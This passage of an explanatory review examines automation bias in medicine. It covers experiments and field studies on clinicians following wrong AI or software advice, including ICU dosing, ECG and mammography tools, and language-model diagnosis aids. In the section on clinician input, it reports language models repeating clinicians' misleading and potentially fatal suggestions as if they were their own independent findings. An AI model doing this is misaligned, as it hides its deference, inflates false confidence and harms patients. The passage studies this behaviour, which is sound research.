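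Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning, the technique of training software on examples, chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar with it. Clinicians with greater familiarity were more confident but scored slightly lower. They also rated the recommendations more helpful, despite using them less. Their scepticism protected them from the wrong recommendations, but most of the advice they rejected was good.

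### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Patients with sepsis often need fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Too much or too little of either can kill, and nobody knows the best dose for each patient. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

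For each of six patients, the doctor read the notes, examined the mannequin and stated doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed the AI's doses with explanations, and the doctor could revise her own. Finally, the doctor said whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had made up all six recommendations, two of which were unsafe.

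Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where the doctor did not stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In about 13 of the 76 unsafe trials, the doctor would have let the dose go ahead, and in about six of those would not have consulted anyone.

These doctors did much better than the students who received wrong alerts, in large part because the errors were so large. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. They acknowledge that this definition may lead the study to overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice.

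In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the AI's unsafe recommendations stood out mainly in their vasopressor doses. The study analysed the 19 doctors whose eye movements the equipment could record. Before seeing any advice, these doctors' vasopressor doses differed from the group's average by 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Their final doses were 0.04 away from the AI's safe recommendations and 0.30 away from its unsafe ones. Their final fluid doses were on average about as far from the safe recommendations (171 ml an hour) as from the unsafe ones (155 ml an hour).

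The procedure also helped, because each doctor had already examined the patient and committed to a dose that she could compare with the AI's. The doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time. Being asked about stopping an automatic dose also reminded them that the dose might be dangerous.

The eye-tracking data fit this account. Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704), but they did not look more often at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They also did not clearly look more at the explanations, although 19 doctors are too few to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doctors did not try to work out why the advice might be unsafe. The doctors may not have needed to if the dose was obviously far from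 their own. A moderate overdose, within the range that other doctors might choose, would not stand out in this way, and they might accept it without rechecking the evidence.

Some doctors who refused the AI's dose were still influenced by it. Doctors changed their own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The change as a share of the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor could therefore reject an extreme dose and still prescribe more or less than she had first intended, as Rosbach's pathologists moved partway towards wrong estimates. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have given a senior colleague the chance to correct them.

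Doctors in the simulation stopped 29% of safe recommendations. This would matter more in a real unit, where unsafe advice should be much rarer than one in three. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about eight unsafe and 287 safe recommendations in every 1,000. After disagreeing with so much safe advice, a doctor could easily come to no longer see her own disagreement as a sign of danger.

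In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

### A wrong label that experience did not correct

None of these doctors and students learned what happened to their patients. In practice, clinicians might discover a tool's faults as they see results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians.

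Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with "Lyndsay syndrome", an invented disease, and decided whether to give each one an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. Patients appeared one at a time with the AI's label, and after each decision the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

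The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups and the best policy was to treat everyone. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

Physicians in the first experiment gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. In the second, the figures were 78% and 37%. The table shows what the average physician would have seen, with the recoveries calculated from the programmed rates.

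| | Drug worked: "highly sensitive" | Drug worked: "less sensitive" | Drug useless: "highly sensitive" | Drug useless: "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, out of 30 | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Treated and recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Not treated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Not treated but recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
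| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

When the drug worked, following the labels made them look accurate. About 65% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label recovered, compared with 48% of the others, but only because more of them got the drug. A physician could see the mistake only by comparing recovery among treated patients, which was 70% in both groups. Following the labels also left her with about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group, too few to learn how those patients fared without the drug.

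This explanation cannot apply when the drug was useless, because 70% of each group recovered with or without it. However, the physician would have seen about 16 patients recover after taking the drug in one group and eight in the other. If she remembered these recoveries and overlooked those of untreated patients, she would conclude that the drug worked, and that it worked better in the group she treated more often. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often did rate it more highly, although this correlation does not prove that one caused the other.

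Some of the trust in the labels was reasonable. When a physician has treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, the recovery rates can easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance. The instructions described the patients as classified by an AI and gave no reason to doubt the classification, and Vinas and colleagues think many participants assumed that someone had validated the system. Believing that the useless drug worked is harder to defend, since the average physician left 19 patients with the "less sensitive" label untreated and saw about 13 of them recover.

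The AI was only partly responsible for that belief, however. Even without software, people tend to overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, which is why the researchers chose a 70% recovery rate. The labels did cause the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups, because nothing else distinguished the groups. Nobody treated unlabelled patients, so the experiments cannot show how many of the wrong treatment decisions the AI caused. If physicians would have given the working drug to 89% of unlabelled patients, the "less sensitive" label kept it from a third of the patients in that group. If they would have given it to 72%, the labels shifted the drug from one half of the patients to the other and left the total number treated about the same.

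In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability predicted how closely they followed the labels. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among anonymous internet users, with a classification they did not explicitly present as the work of an AI. This gives some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that people would make the same mistake with a human source.

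The researchers recruited the physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and relied on their word that they were doctors. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, and could only give the drug or withhold it. In practice, a doctor might notice that a patient with the "less sensitive" label resembled others who had done well on the drug, so the experiment may underestimate doctors' chances of spotting an individual error. It may also overestimate their chances of learning from outcomes, because in practice they would wait days or weeks for each result and often be unable to tell whether the drug or something else had produced it.

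### Pooled estimates

*Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) covers research from several fields, with a focus on health care. It reports that most studies found better overall performance with decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

Writers on automation bias often cite Goddard for a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision when the advice is wrong, but they disagree about where the figure comes from. Some present it as the result of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the trade publication PSQH, attributes it to a 2014 paper by Goddard and two colleagues. The article credits the same team's 2012 review with a different finding, that clinicians gave up correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the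 time.

A 26% increase in risk normally means a relative increase. If clinicians would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases unaided, a 26% relative increase would make them wrong in about 25, whereas an increase of 26 percentage points would make them wrong in 46. The experiments tested such different tasks, and the relative increase varied so much between them, that an average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool. The increase was about 19% for the residents in Tsai's ECG experiment and 58% for Lyell's students when the software failed to flag the dangerous drug. When the software gave false alerts about safe drugs, the students' error rate rose almost ninefold, because they seldom made that mistake unaided.

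The range of 6% to 11% is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the researchers counted. Friedman's participants gave up a correct diagnosis in 6% of all cases, but in 15% of the cases they had diagnosed correctly on their own.

Jackson and colleagues screened 5,850 articles for their 2026 scoping review and included 45. Scoping reviews map the research on a topic and do not normally produce a pooled estimate. The review found that AI systems that give reasons for their suggestions can increase clinicians' trust, but can also lead them to trust wrong recommendations too much, as may have happened in the antidepressant experiment. Clinicians' existing attitudes to AI also affected whether they accepted its advice. Vinas found no such effect, perhaps because her physicians had so little other information that both sceptics and enthusiasts relied on the label.

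## Experiments with wrong answers and drafts from language models

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses two language models' answers about the same patient as examples of a weaker and a stronger response. The patient, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma, had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. She turned blue, shook with chills and had an unstable pulse and blood pressure. She recovered and wanted her next dose, due in two weeks. In the weaker response, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that a cautious second attempt was reasonable, given her wishes and the lack of alternatives. It listed three drugs to give beforehand, a slower infusion and checks of her vital signs every 15 minutes. In the stronger response, GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist,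 because the guidance after such a severe reaction is to stop the drug.

An alert or a percentage gives a doctor a conclusion without the reasons for it. Gemini's answer included reasons, along with precautions that would be sensible if the infusion went ahead, so a doctor who reads it critically finds a careful plan. Nothing in the answer points her to the guidance to stop the drug, which would change her mind.

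Free text can also lack the hesitation and self-contradiction that doctors use to tell when a colleague doesn't know enough, because a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Sánchez considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested it directly.

### What the answers leave out

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from 100 cases in which primary care doctors had sent written questions to specialists at Stanford. They listed possible actions for each case, 4,249 in total across the cases, and three physicians rated how much good or harm each action would do. A model committed an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action, and an error of omission if it failed to recommend an action the patient needed.

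The first version of the study tested 31 models. Omissions made up about half of the models' harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones. The worst model made at least one severely harmful error in 22.2% of cases, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in about 9%.

The cases themselves partly explain why omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors. When a program chose actions at random, omissions still made up 63.9% of its severe errors, presumably because the cases offered more chances to leave out a vital action than to recommend a dangerous one. According to the revised paper, the automated grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. A doctor might well fill in those implied steps herself.

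LiSA 1.0, a system that looks up medical references before it answers, recommended every important action in 67.1% of cases, the highest share of any model. A doctor who took its answers as complete would have missed something important in about a third of the cases. But ten internists who worked through 30 of the cases without AI scored 15.6 percentage points lower on completeness than the average model. A control program that recommended only reassurance made severe errors in more cases than any of the models did.

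An omission in the model's answer becomes a machine-induced error only if the answer keeps the doctor from thinking of the missing step when she would have thought of it on her own. The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because it scored the models' answers without giving them to a doctor.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave doctors wrong answers. Between June and August 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

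Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. A registry entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

For each vignette, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, a leading diagnosis and the next steps. Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received.

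| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because they include the three vignettes on which both groups received sound advice. Assuming the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group's average of 76.1% over all six means that its leading diagnoses on the flawed vignettes were right about 62% of the time, 29 percentage points below the control group's rate. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their accuracy fell by about 41 points.

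The control group, however, received error-free advice, and nobody worked unaided. The experiments by Dratsch and Gaube have the same weakness. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 62% of the flawed vignettes correctly, the planted errors did no net harm. Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations significantly degrade physicians' performance, but their figures show this only relative to performance with correct recommendations. Even if the whole difference between the groups were harm caused by the errors, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu could still object that wrong advice from a colleague would have done as much harm.

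The trial also can't show that the training failed. Every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

The reasoning score fell less than the accuracy of the leading diagnosis. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for any plausible diagnosis and for useful next steps. Some physicians who put the wrong disease first probably still listed the right one, or ordered a test that could have led them to it. With a real patient, they might correct such a mistake once the test result arrived.

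### Physicians who resisted a fluent explanation

In August 2026 Xu and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that comes close to the test Sánchez found missing. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes the experiment, in which nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, looked at pictures of skin with an AI's prediction. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, some predictions came with only a confidence level, while others came with similar images, a heat map of the important areas or a plain-language explanation from a language model.

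In one study, laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous with help from an AI. The language model's explanations changed their accuracy more than any other format, raising it by about 13% when the AI was right and lowering it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If these figures are percentage points, the AI would have to be right more than 62% of the time for the explanations to help laypeople on balance. The study's AI was right often enough that laypeople improved overall.

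Zewe reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A reader can check a specific claim, such as that a mole has an irregular lower edge, against the picture, but has nothing to check in a remark that it has "concerning features". Laypeople were also more confident in their wrong answers when the language model helped them.

The physicians had the harder task of listing the skin diseases a picture might show. Their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. They did best when the AI gave only its prediction, and the language model's explanations helped them less than any other kind. Medical students doing the same task deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu suggests that an experienced physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a beginner uses the explanation to form one.

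Physicians were more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, and most likely when that answer included an explanation from the language model. This pattern is consistent with anchoring.

The difference in tasks may explain some of the gap between laypeople and physicians. Accepting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means giving up the right one, whereas a physician listing several diseases can add the AI's wrong suggestion and keep her own.

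The two studies measured different things, which may partly explain why the physicians in Pakistan seem to have been far easier to mislead. Xu and colleagues tested people with and without the AI, while Qazi's comparison group had correct advice. Physicians unaffected by wrong advice would look resilient in the first design, but could appear to have lost a great deal in the second if correct advice helped the comparison group. Participants also had different evidence. A doctor can see whether a rash fits the AI's suggestion, but a written case contains only the findings its author chose to include.

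### Lists without the right diagnosis

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 physicians at one Chinese hospital, from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists (specialists in blood diseases). Each read the admission records of five real patients with rare blood diseases and gave a diagnosis before seeing any advice from the model. The physicians answered again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after reading its step-by-step reasoning.

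The list of suggestions helped the less experienced physicians enough that their results no longer differed significantly from the haematologists', who gained little. Showing the reasoning along with the list brought no significant further improvement. In a separate test on 158 patient records, an earlier version of the model included the right disease among its ten suggestions 70.3% of the time.

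Yu and colleagues call the model's response "biased" when its list of diseases omitted the right one. In those cases, the odds that a physician's answer failed to improve were about 46 times as high as when the list included it. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The published ratio mostly shows that a list doesn't help when the diagnosis is missing from it, though the paper presents the ratio as evidence that biased output misleads doctors. The calculation combines answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse. A physician who did not know the disease was unlikely to find it using a list that left it out, so the ratio would be high even if nobody had abandoned a right answer. The number of physicians who were right at first and then changed their minds would be a better measure of harm, but the ratio does not separate them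 from the rest.

Physicians rated the model's information much lower when the list had missed the diagnosis. They gave their ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show whether they would have noticed the omission at the bedside.

The larger test also compared the model with the doctors who had admitted the patients. The two tended to do badly on the same patients, with a correlation of 0.57 between the doctors' scores and the model's success in listing the disease. This overlap would limit how much the model could help or harm the doctors' performance.

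Yu and colleagues ran each of these records through seven models five times, and the lists changed between runs. ChatGPT-4o's lists changed the most, and the more accurate models generally varied more. Two doctors with the same patient could therefore receive different advice. Unlike a fault in an ECG program, an error in a language model's answer may disappear when the doctor asks again, but she has little reason to do so if the first answer reads well.

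### Good advice that physicians left out

Access to a strong language model has sometimes helped physicians very little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median diagnostic score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

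The formula for net gain gives a rough estimate of how much of the right advice those physicians took. The estimate treats the scores as shares of cases and assumes that the physicians' errors were independent of the model's. With the model at 90% and the physician at 74%, only the model would be right in 23.4% of cases and only the physician in 7.4%. A net gain of two points would mean that the uptake of right advice, *r*, was about 0.09 if the physicians took no wrong advice, and about 0.18 if the uptake of wrong advice, *w*, was 0.3. Both values are far below the 0.83 in Lyell's prescribing experiment. But some physicians may never have asked GPT-4 about a case, or may have asked in a way that produced a poorer answer than the researchers got.

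The pattern did not hold for every task. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 67 attending physicians and 25 residents answered questions about five complex patients, weighing tests, treatments and risks. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with only conventional resources.

In the revised version of their paper, Wu and colleagues report a randomised study of 101 physicians that used the much newer GPT-5.4. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases: two without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat assistant and two with any resource they liked. The score rewarded needed actions and penalised harmful ones, giving more weight to the more serious ones. Physicians scored significantly higher with AI assistance.

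The physicians still used little of what the assistant offered. The chat transcripts cover 222 cases handled by 72 of the physicians, who sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. The assistant suggested many appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the assistant's answers, so each set of recommendations included useful steps missing from the other. The researchers did not plant any errors, and the scores do not measure how often a wrong suggestion replaced a right idea.

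In all of these trials the physicians wrote the final answer, so the model's text reached it only if they chose to include it. When a model drafts a reply to a patient or a visit note, its text stays unless the clinician changes it. Both *r* and *w* should therefore be higher with drafts, because good advice that a busy physician would not have bothered to copy remains in the draft, as does any mistake she fails to notice.

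In the worked example, the clinician is 80% accurate and the machine is 90% accurate. With *r* at 0.6 and *w* at 0.3, the machine corrected 108 errors per 1,000 cases and induced 24. If drafting raised *r* to 0.9 and *w* to 0.7, the machine would correct 162 errors and induce 56. Accuracy would rise from 88.4% to 90.6%, but machine-induced errors would more than double. Although the values of *r* and *w* are invented, they show that a hospital could switch from answers to drafts and have fewer errors overall but more patients harmed by wrong advice.

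A draft also makes omissions harder to notice. If a drafted reply to a patient with a new rash doesn't mention stopping the antibiotic, it still looks polite and complete. To find the gap, the clinician has to work out what she would have written, which is most of the work the draft was meant to save.

### The clinician's own mistake, returned as advice

Clinicians can also influence the model. A doctor's question often includes her own suspicion, and the answer may repeat it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect with 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 variants of eight models, with some models set to do different amounts of reasoning before answering.

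Each variant first answered from the case description alone. It then received the same description with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the list included the right diagnosis. The other omitted it and gave next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest, some of which could harm the patient.

The models adopted much of the input they received. When the clinician's list was sound, the share of runs in which the model named at least three of the same next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models' lists included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, although some of that gain came from copying the clinician's list.

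With the misleading list, the right diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average. The average conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Change in how often its list included the right diagnosis, after misleading input | Share of the clinician's potentially fatal steps it repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 points | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | Between −1.7 and −4.4 points | 25.9% |
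| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 points (could be chance) | 11.1% |

Averaged over all 21 variants, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps, but they repeated only 5.3% in more than half of 20 runs.

Lopez and colleagues call this effect content steering and distinguish it from flattery. Flattery such as "you are right" shows the doctor that the model's output is agreeing with her, whereas steered output includes her idea among the model's own findings, as if it had been reached independently.

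A language model's agreement is weaker evidence for a doctor's diagnosis if her opinion influenced its answer. Suppose she is 60% sure of a diagnosis. If a model that has not seen her opinion names the same disease 90% of the time when she is right and 10% of the time when she is wrong, then by Bayes' rule its agreement should raise her confidence to 93%. Now suppose she tells the model what she suspects, and it agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement should then raise her confidence only to 78%. If she doesn't realise that her words shaped the answer, she will be too confident in the diagnosis.

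When a model repeats a doctor's mistake, the error is not usually machine-induced, since the doctor had already made it. It becomes machine-induced if she would have consulted a colleague or ordered another test but didn't because the model agreed with her. Lopez and colleagues simulated the clinician's side of the conversation, so their study can't show how often this happens.

The skin study suggests that a doctor should form her own view before reading the AI's answer, and Lopez's results suggest that the doctor should then leave that view out of her question to the AI.

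### Whether newer models change the result

Several of the studies used models that are now old. Qazi's study used GPT-4o, the model most affected by misleading input in Lopez's tests.

| Study | Model the clinicians used | Source of the wrong answers | Who worked without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | The model's own errors, not analysed separately | Other physicians |
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Researchers, in three of six vignettes | Nobody |
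| Yu and colleagues | ChatGPT-o1 | Lists that missed the diagnosis | The same physicians, always first |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | The model's own errors, not analysed separately | The same physicians, on other cases |

The age of the model matters least for Qazi's result, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A later trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same approach with ChatGPT-5.1. A physician who reads a plausible wrong diagnosis faces much the same problem whichever model supposedly wrote it, but a better model changes how often physicians see one. In Qazi's trial, they saw one in half of the vignettes.

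In Lopez's tests with misleading input, the effect of reasoning depended on the model. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and far fewer with it. More reasoning did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points across its settings.

It is less clear that progress in general ability will reduce omissions. In the first version of their benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared the models' results with the same models' scores on well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning. Safety correlated moderately with two of those tests (0.61 and 0.64). Completeness, the measure of whether an answer included every important action, correlated with none of them, and a model's age, size and reasoning ability did not predict it either. However, all the models had come out within about a year, which is too short a period to rule out a longer trend.

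The wording of a prompt also affects what a model leaves out. In the revised study, general-purpose models performed best only when the researchers told them to be thorough, while specialised clinical systems did not need the instruction. A physician who types a short question into a general chatbot may therefore get a less complete answer than the same model gives in a benchmark.

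## What happens when the systems are in use

Experimenters know which advice is wrong, and they can have clinicians judge the same cases without it. A hospital that installs a decision-support tool, however, may learn only months later which decisions were wrong, and it rarely has a record of what the clinician would have decided alone. Field studies involve real patients and a tool that makes its usual mistakes at its usual rate. But most compare totals, such as the number of cancers found with and without the software, in which the errors the tool corrected offset the errors it caused.

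A few studies start from the system's errors and trace each one through the patient's records. They can show that a wrong output led to a wrong treatment, but not that the doctor would have avoided it without the system.

### False readings of atrial fibrillation that doctors let stand

The most direct field evidence comes from ECGs. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 2,298 tracings, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 tracings from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients, the physician who ordered the ECG did not correct the error.

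Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Bogun and colleagues report that the 39 were 10% of all patients with a false reading, but they were 42% of the 92 patients whose physicians did not correct the reading.

Another 11% of the patients with a false reading, 43 people, received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. This diagnosis is hard to overturn because, if the patient's next ECG is normal, the doctor can conclude that the fibrillation has stopped for now rather than that the first reading was wrong.

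Some of the 92 physicians would probably have misread the tracing even without the computer's reading. In Tsai's experiment with residents, about half of the agreement with wrong computer readings would have happened anyway. If the same proportion held here, the computer's reading caused about 45 of the 92 errors. This is a rough guess, because the tracings and the doctors were different.

The Swedish study by Lindow and colleagues asked the same question in primary care, where doctors corrected a much smaller share of the errors.

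| | Bogun and colleagues, hospital | Lindow and colleagues, primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (or flutter, in Sweden) | 1,085 | 988 |
| Patients with a false reading | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Errors the doctor left uncorrected | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of 77 with the doctor's reading on record (47%) |
| Uncorrected errors per 100 patients with the computer diagnosis | 8.5 | 3.6 to 4.9 |

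The Swedish doctors were worse at catching errors, but fewer errors got past them per 100 computer diagnoses because their program made fewer. Part of the gap arises because the hospital study could include several tracings per patient, giving the program several chances to misread one, while the Swedish study used only the first. Still, a hospital that looked only at how often its doctors corrected the program could easily prefer a system that let more errors through.

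The reasons for the Swedish visits help to explain why so many errors went uncorrected. About half of the patients with a false reading had come for a scheduled check of their blood pressure, diabetes or heart condition, and only 3% had come because of palpitations. The doctors were not investigating an irregular heartbeat, and since many people with atrial fibrillation feel nothing, a lack of symptoms did not contradict the printout.

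Other people later corrected the diagnosis for five of the 12 patients who had started anticoagulants for a rhythm they did not have, either at follow-up or at the regional service that supervises such treatment. Lindow and colleagues suggest that specialists at this service could reread the ECG of every patient sent to them, which would add an expert check after the doctor's decision.

Both studies began with tracings that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, so they cover only errors of commission. The Swedish centres recorded 15,799 ECGs in the same six months. Any fibrillation that both the computer and the doctor missed is among the tracings that nobody reread.

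Smith's 2019 study drew on 24,123 consecutive ECG tracings. He reports on his ECG blog that when the conventional program was wrong about atrial fibrillation, the program and physician together were right 62% of the time. He concludes that the wrong readings misled the physicians. They may have, but the figure alone does not establish it, because physicians might have found those tracings hard even without the program.

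### Older marking software on mammograms

The evidence from mammography covers a longer period and far more patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first software for marking mammograms in 1998, based on promising tests on selected images. Over the next four years, seven of 43 facilities in three US states began to use it. The table compares mammograms read at those seven facilities before and after they adopted the software.

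| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for further tests | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000 but found almost no additional cancers. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist called suspicious, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%. With only 156 cancers in the second period, that rise could be due to chance, or it could be a real benefit that the study was too small to detect.

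The extra recalls are closer to a count of induced errors than most field data. A mark on a mammogram can lead a radiologist to recall a healthy woman but seldom leads the radiologist to decide against a recall, so prevented recalls do little to offset the false alarms. The women and radiologists at these facilities were also much the same before and after the software was introduced. Other changes at the same time may still have affected the number of recalls.

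Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly given the all-clear, was about 91.5% either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software, when they might still have been learning which marks to ignore, made no difference to the results.

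In 2002 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began to pay more for mammograms read with the software. The share of Medicare screening mammograms read with it rose from less than 5% in 2001 to 74% in 2008. Lehman and colleagues put its cost at more than $400 million a year.

Their most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. Sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. About five in every 1,000 mammograms were from women with cancer, so the difference would mean roughly one more missed cancer for every 3,000 mammograms. One would expect this if the absence of a mark reassures readers, as it seemed to in Alberdi's experiment.

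Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but these radiologists used the software at some sites and not at others, and the sites may have differed in their patients or working conditions. They also read only 45,990 mammograms without the software, compared with 337,572 with it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, and they cite a large laboratory study in which the software's marks had no effect on radiologists' readings.

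The number of false marks probably explains why the software helped so little. According to Lehman and colleagues, the most optimistic estimate is that it would lead radiologists to one additional cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of marks for each one that helps her will start to dismiss them quickly, including some that are correct. That would also explain why the early adopters recalled more women, while the later and larger group in the other study did not. If radiologists had learned to disregard the marks, they would have avoided the false alarms but also lost the benefit of the correct marks.

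The software did better as a substitute for the second radiologist who reads each mammogram in many European programmes. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using the software with two readers without it. The single reader found 87.2% of the cancers detected by either method and the pair found 87.7%, though the single reader recalled slightly more women. No single reader worked without the software, so the trial cannot show how much the software's marks contributed.

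### Newer software in the Swedish trial

MASAI, a trial of newer AI in Swedish breast screening, also compared the software with two readers. Its final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, are much better than those for the older marks. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

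The two generations of software differ in what they compute, but the Swedish programme also gave the AI a different job.

| | Older software in US practice | AI in the Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Marked suspicious areas | Scored each examination for risk, and marked suspicious findings |
| Who read the mammogram | Usually one radiologist | One or two radiologists, depending on the score |
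| What researchers compared it with | Reading without the software | Two radiologists without AI |
| How they compared it | Observation of ordinary practice | Random assignment of women |
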